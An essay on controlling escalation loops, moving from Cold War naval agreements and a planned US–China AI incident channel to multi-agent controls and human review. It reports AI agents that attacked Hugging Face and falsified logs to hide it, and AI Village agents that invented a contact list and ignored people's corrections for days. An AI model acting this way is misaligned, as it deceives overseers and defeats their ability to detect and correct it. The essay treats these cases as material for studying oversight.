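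A hotline works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined. Even a clear message may not change what the other side does. On 29 July 1914, Germany warned Russia that further Russian mobilisation would force Germany to mobilise too, and Russia mobilised anyway. Communication helps most when a false assumption is causing the escalation.

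The Incidents at Sea agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, went further by changing what crews did. Their warships had been shadowing each other at close range, and sometimes collided or pointed guns at each other. The agreement required ships to keep clear of one another, signal their intentions and avoid simulating attacks. A captain who no longer sees guns trained on his ship has less reason to train his own, so the rule lowers the loop gain as well as improving information. The two navies also met every year to review complaints.

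In *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones credits the agreement with reducing dangerous encounters. Some of the improvement may have come from warmer relations in the early 1970s, but the navies kept meeting when relations soured. The agreement did not prevent deliberate confrontation. In 1988 Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships sailing through Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

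### The US–China channel for AI incidents

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They match closely, except that the American statement uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese one uses "AI", and neither defines an incident.

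The hotline that the US and China have proposed has a purpose similar to that of Johnson's message about the Liberty. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, one government could use it to warn the other that an autonomous system had done something that looked like an attack. Both governments want to avoid a flash war.

The channel has no track record yet. As of mid-November, no public statement had specified who would staff it or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and would probably need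 technical staff to do this. Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could be one trigger. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified logs to try to hide what they were doing. If that kind of concealment worked, a government would not know it had an incident to report.

A phone call would also be too slow for some exchanges. If two automated systems respond to each other once a second and it takes ten minutes to get the right officials on the line, the systems will have gone through 600 rounds. With a loop gain of 1.01, the responses would by then be about 390 times their original size, while with a gain of 0.99 they would have almost died out. In either case the call could still help in the hours after the incident, because the officials might persuade each other not to follow a cyber exchange with missiles.

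Regular contact before a crisis may matter more than an alarm line. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for "a habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing, roughly what the yearly naval meetings provided. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said before the November talks that he expected the two countries to share practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing them would go further than an alarm line, because testing could catch some dangerous behaviour before it caused an incident.

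### What one organisation can do about its agents

Companies whose AI agents deal with one another face the same question of who can stop a loop. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, made this the basis of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the framework it prepared for the Australian government in August 2026. It sorts controls by the rules that the agents have in common:

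| Who runs the agents | Examples of controls | Who can apply them |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | Fixed formats for messages between agents, caps on how many agents run at once, a way to return to an earlier state | That organisation |
| Several organisations under shared rules | Delays before a transaction takes effect, monitoring of all the agents together, circuit breakers | Mostly whoever runs the shared system, such as a marketplace |
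| Strangers on the open internet | Narrow permissions, or common standards that agents adopt voluntarily | Each organisation for its own agents, or many acting together |

The framework describes a market in which AI agents choose energy suppliers for their users. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and many agents switch to it at once. The supplier responds to the surge by raising its price, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest supplier, which then raises its price too. For failures of this kind, the framework lists no control that one organisation can apply alone. A company could make its agent wait a week before switching, but its customers would pay more in the meantime and the other agents would keep switching as before. A marketplace could slow the whole loop by delaying every switch.

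The same difficulty arises when agents draw on a shared resource. In GovSim, which simulates language models sharing fisheries, pastures and similar resources, the models usually used up the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. The Gradient Institute's researchers argue that an organisation whose agents hold back will lose out to those whose agents do not. They recommend quotas, prices or automatic limits that apply to everybody.

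They also advise keeping the trigger for such a limit secret so that agents cannot game it. Secrecy might also weaken the magnet effect, since nobody can rush to act before a threshold is reached if they don't know what it is. But firms could not plan for a halt, and agents that saw enough halts might work out the threshold anyway.

Most of these controls are proposals, which the researchers present as measures that could work in principle and leave organisations to choose among. Delays have some experimental support, because slower decisions made Wang and Saxena's simulated crash much shallower. But the simulated market had other traders ready to buy during the wait. If nobody is ready to buy, a delay would only spread the same fall over a longer time.

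### Mixing models

An organisation can also try to make its agents less alike by using models from several companies. The framework recommends this, but cites a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. This finding is consistent with the correlation that Ross and colleagues measured between share-trading models.

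Different models can also copy one another's mistakes. In 2025 a public experiment called AI Village asked four agents, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, to organise an event. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to find it. Claude created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it was not there. Using different models did not help once the agents trusted the same false record, much as the traders in Ross and colleagues' market all read the same false commentary.

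A company also cannot control which models its counterparties use, and may not be able to find out unless shared rules require disclosure. Varying when agents act may be easier than varying how they decide, and staggered decisions did reduce the fall in Wang and Saxena's market.

### Human approval as a brake

Requiring a person to approve each action slows a loop and gives someone a chance to see where it is heading, but the requests can easily overwhelm reviewers. Suppose 400 agents each ask for approval once a minute, and a careful check takes two minutes. The agents produce 24,000 requests an hour and a reviewer can handle 30, so the organisation would need 800 reviewers. With fewer, either the agents wait or the reviewers approve requests without reading them properly. The Gradient Institute's researchers warn that reviewers tire of repeated requests and come to trust automated outputs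 too much, so the checking can fail long before anything visibly goes wrong.

One proposal is to cap each reviewer's workload and slow the agents down when requests exceed the cap. Low-risk, reversible actions could go ahead automatically, leaving people to check the serious ones. An organisation can also put known mistakes in the queue to see how many the reviewers catch. Sorting actions by risk can miss a spiral, because each step may look harmless, as any one of bordeebook's price rises would have. The reviewer needs to see the sequence, and preferably the other side's responses too.

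Someone who spots the danger must also be able to stop it. Switching off a supervising agent may leave running any other agents it has started, so the framework recommends that a shutdown pass automatically to all of them. Stopping can also do damage, as it did in 2010 when share dealers' programs paused and took buyers out of a falling market. A human check is most useful on responses that feed a loop, such as forced sales or retaliation, and can be harmful on responses that dampen it.

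Military commanders may not get to choose how long they have to decide. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in November 2026, Bessent, a member of Trump's government, said the two leaders had agreed that no "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is vaguer. It reports Xi as saying that AI should always remain under human control, but doesn't mention military operations. He had already said much the same at the White House in September (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

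Even as Bessent describes it, the agreement covers only the launch of a major operation. An exchange between automated defences could begin with actions too small to count as major, and a person who approved the first strike might have no say in the machines' later responses. To limit escalation, human approval would have to be required wherever the conflict could widen, such as before the first attack on a new kind of target, and the people involved would need enough time to refuse.
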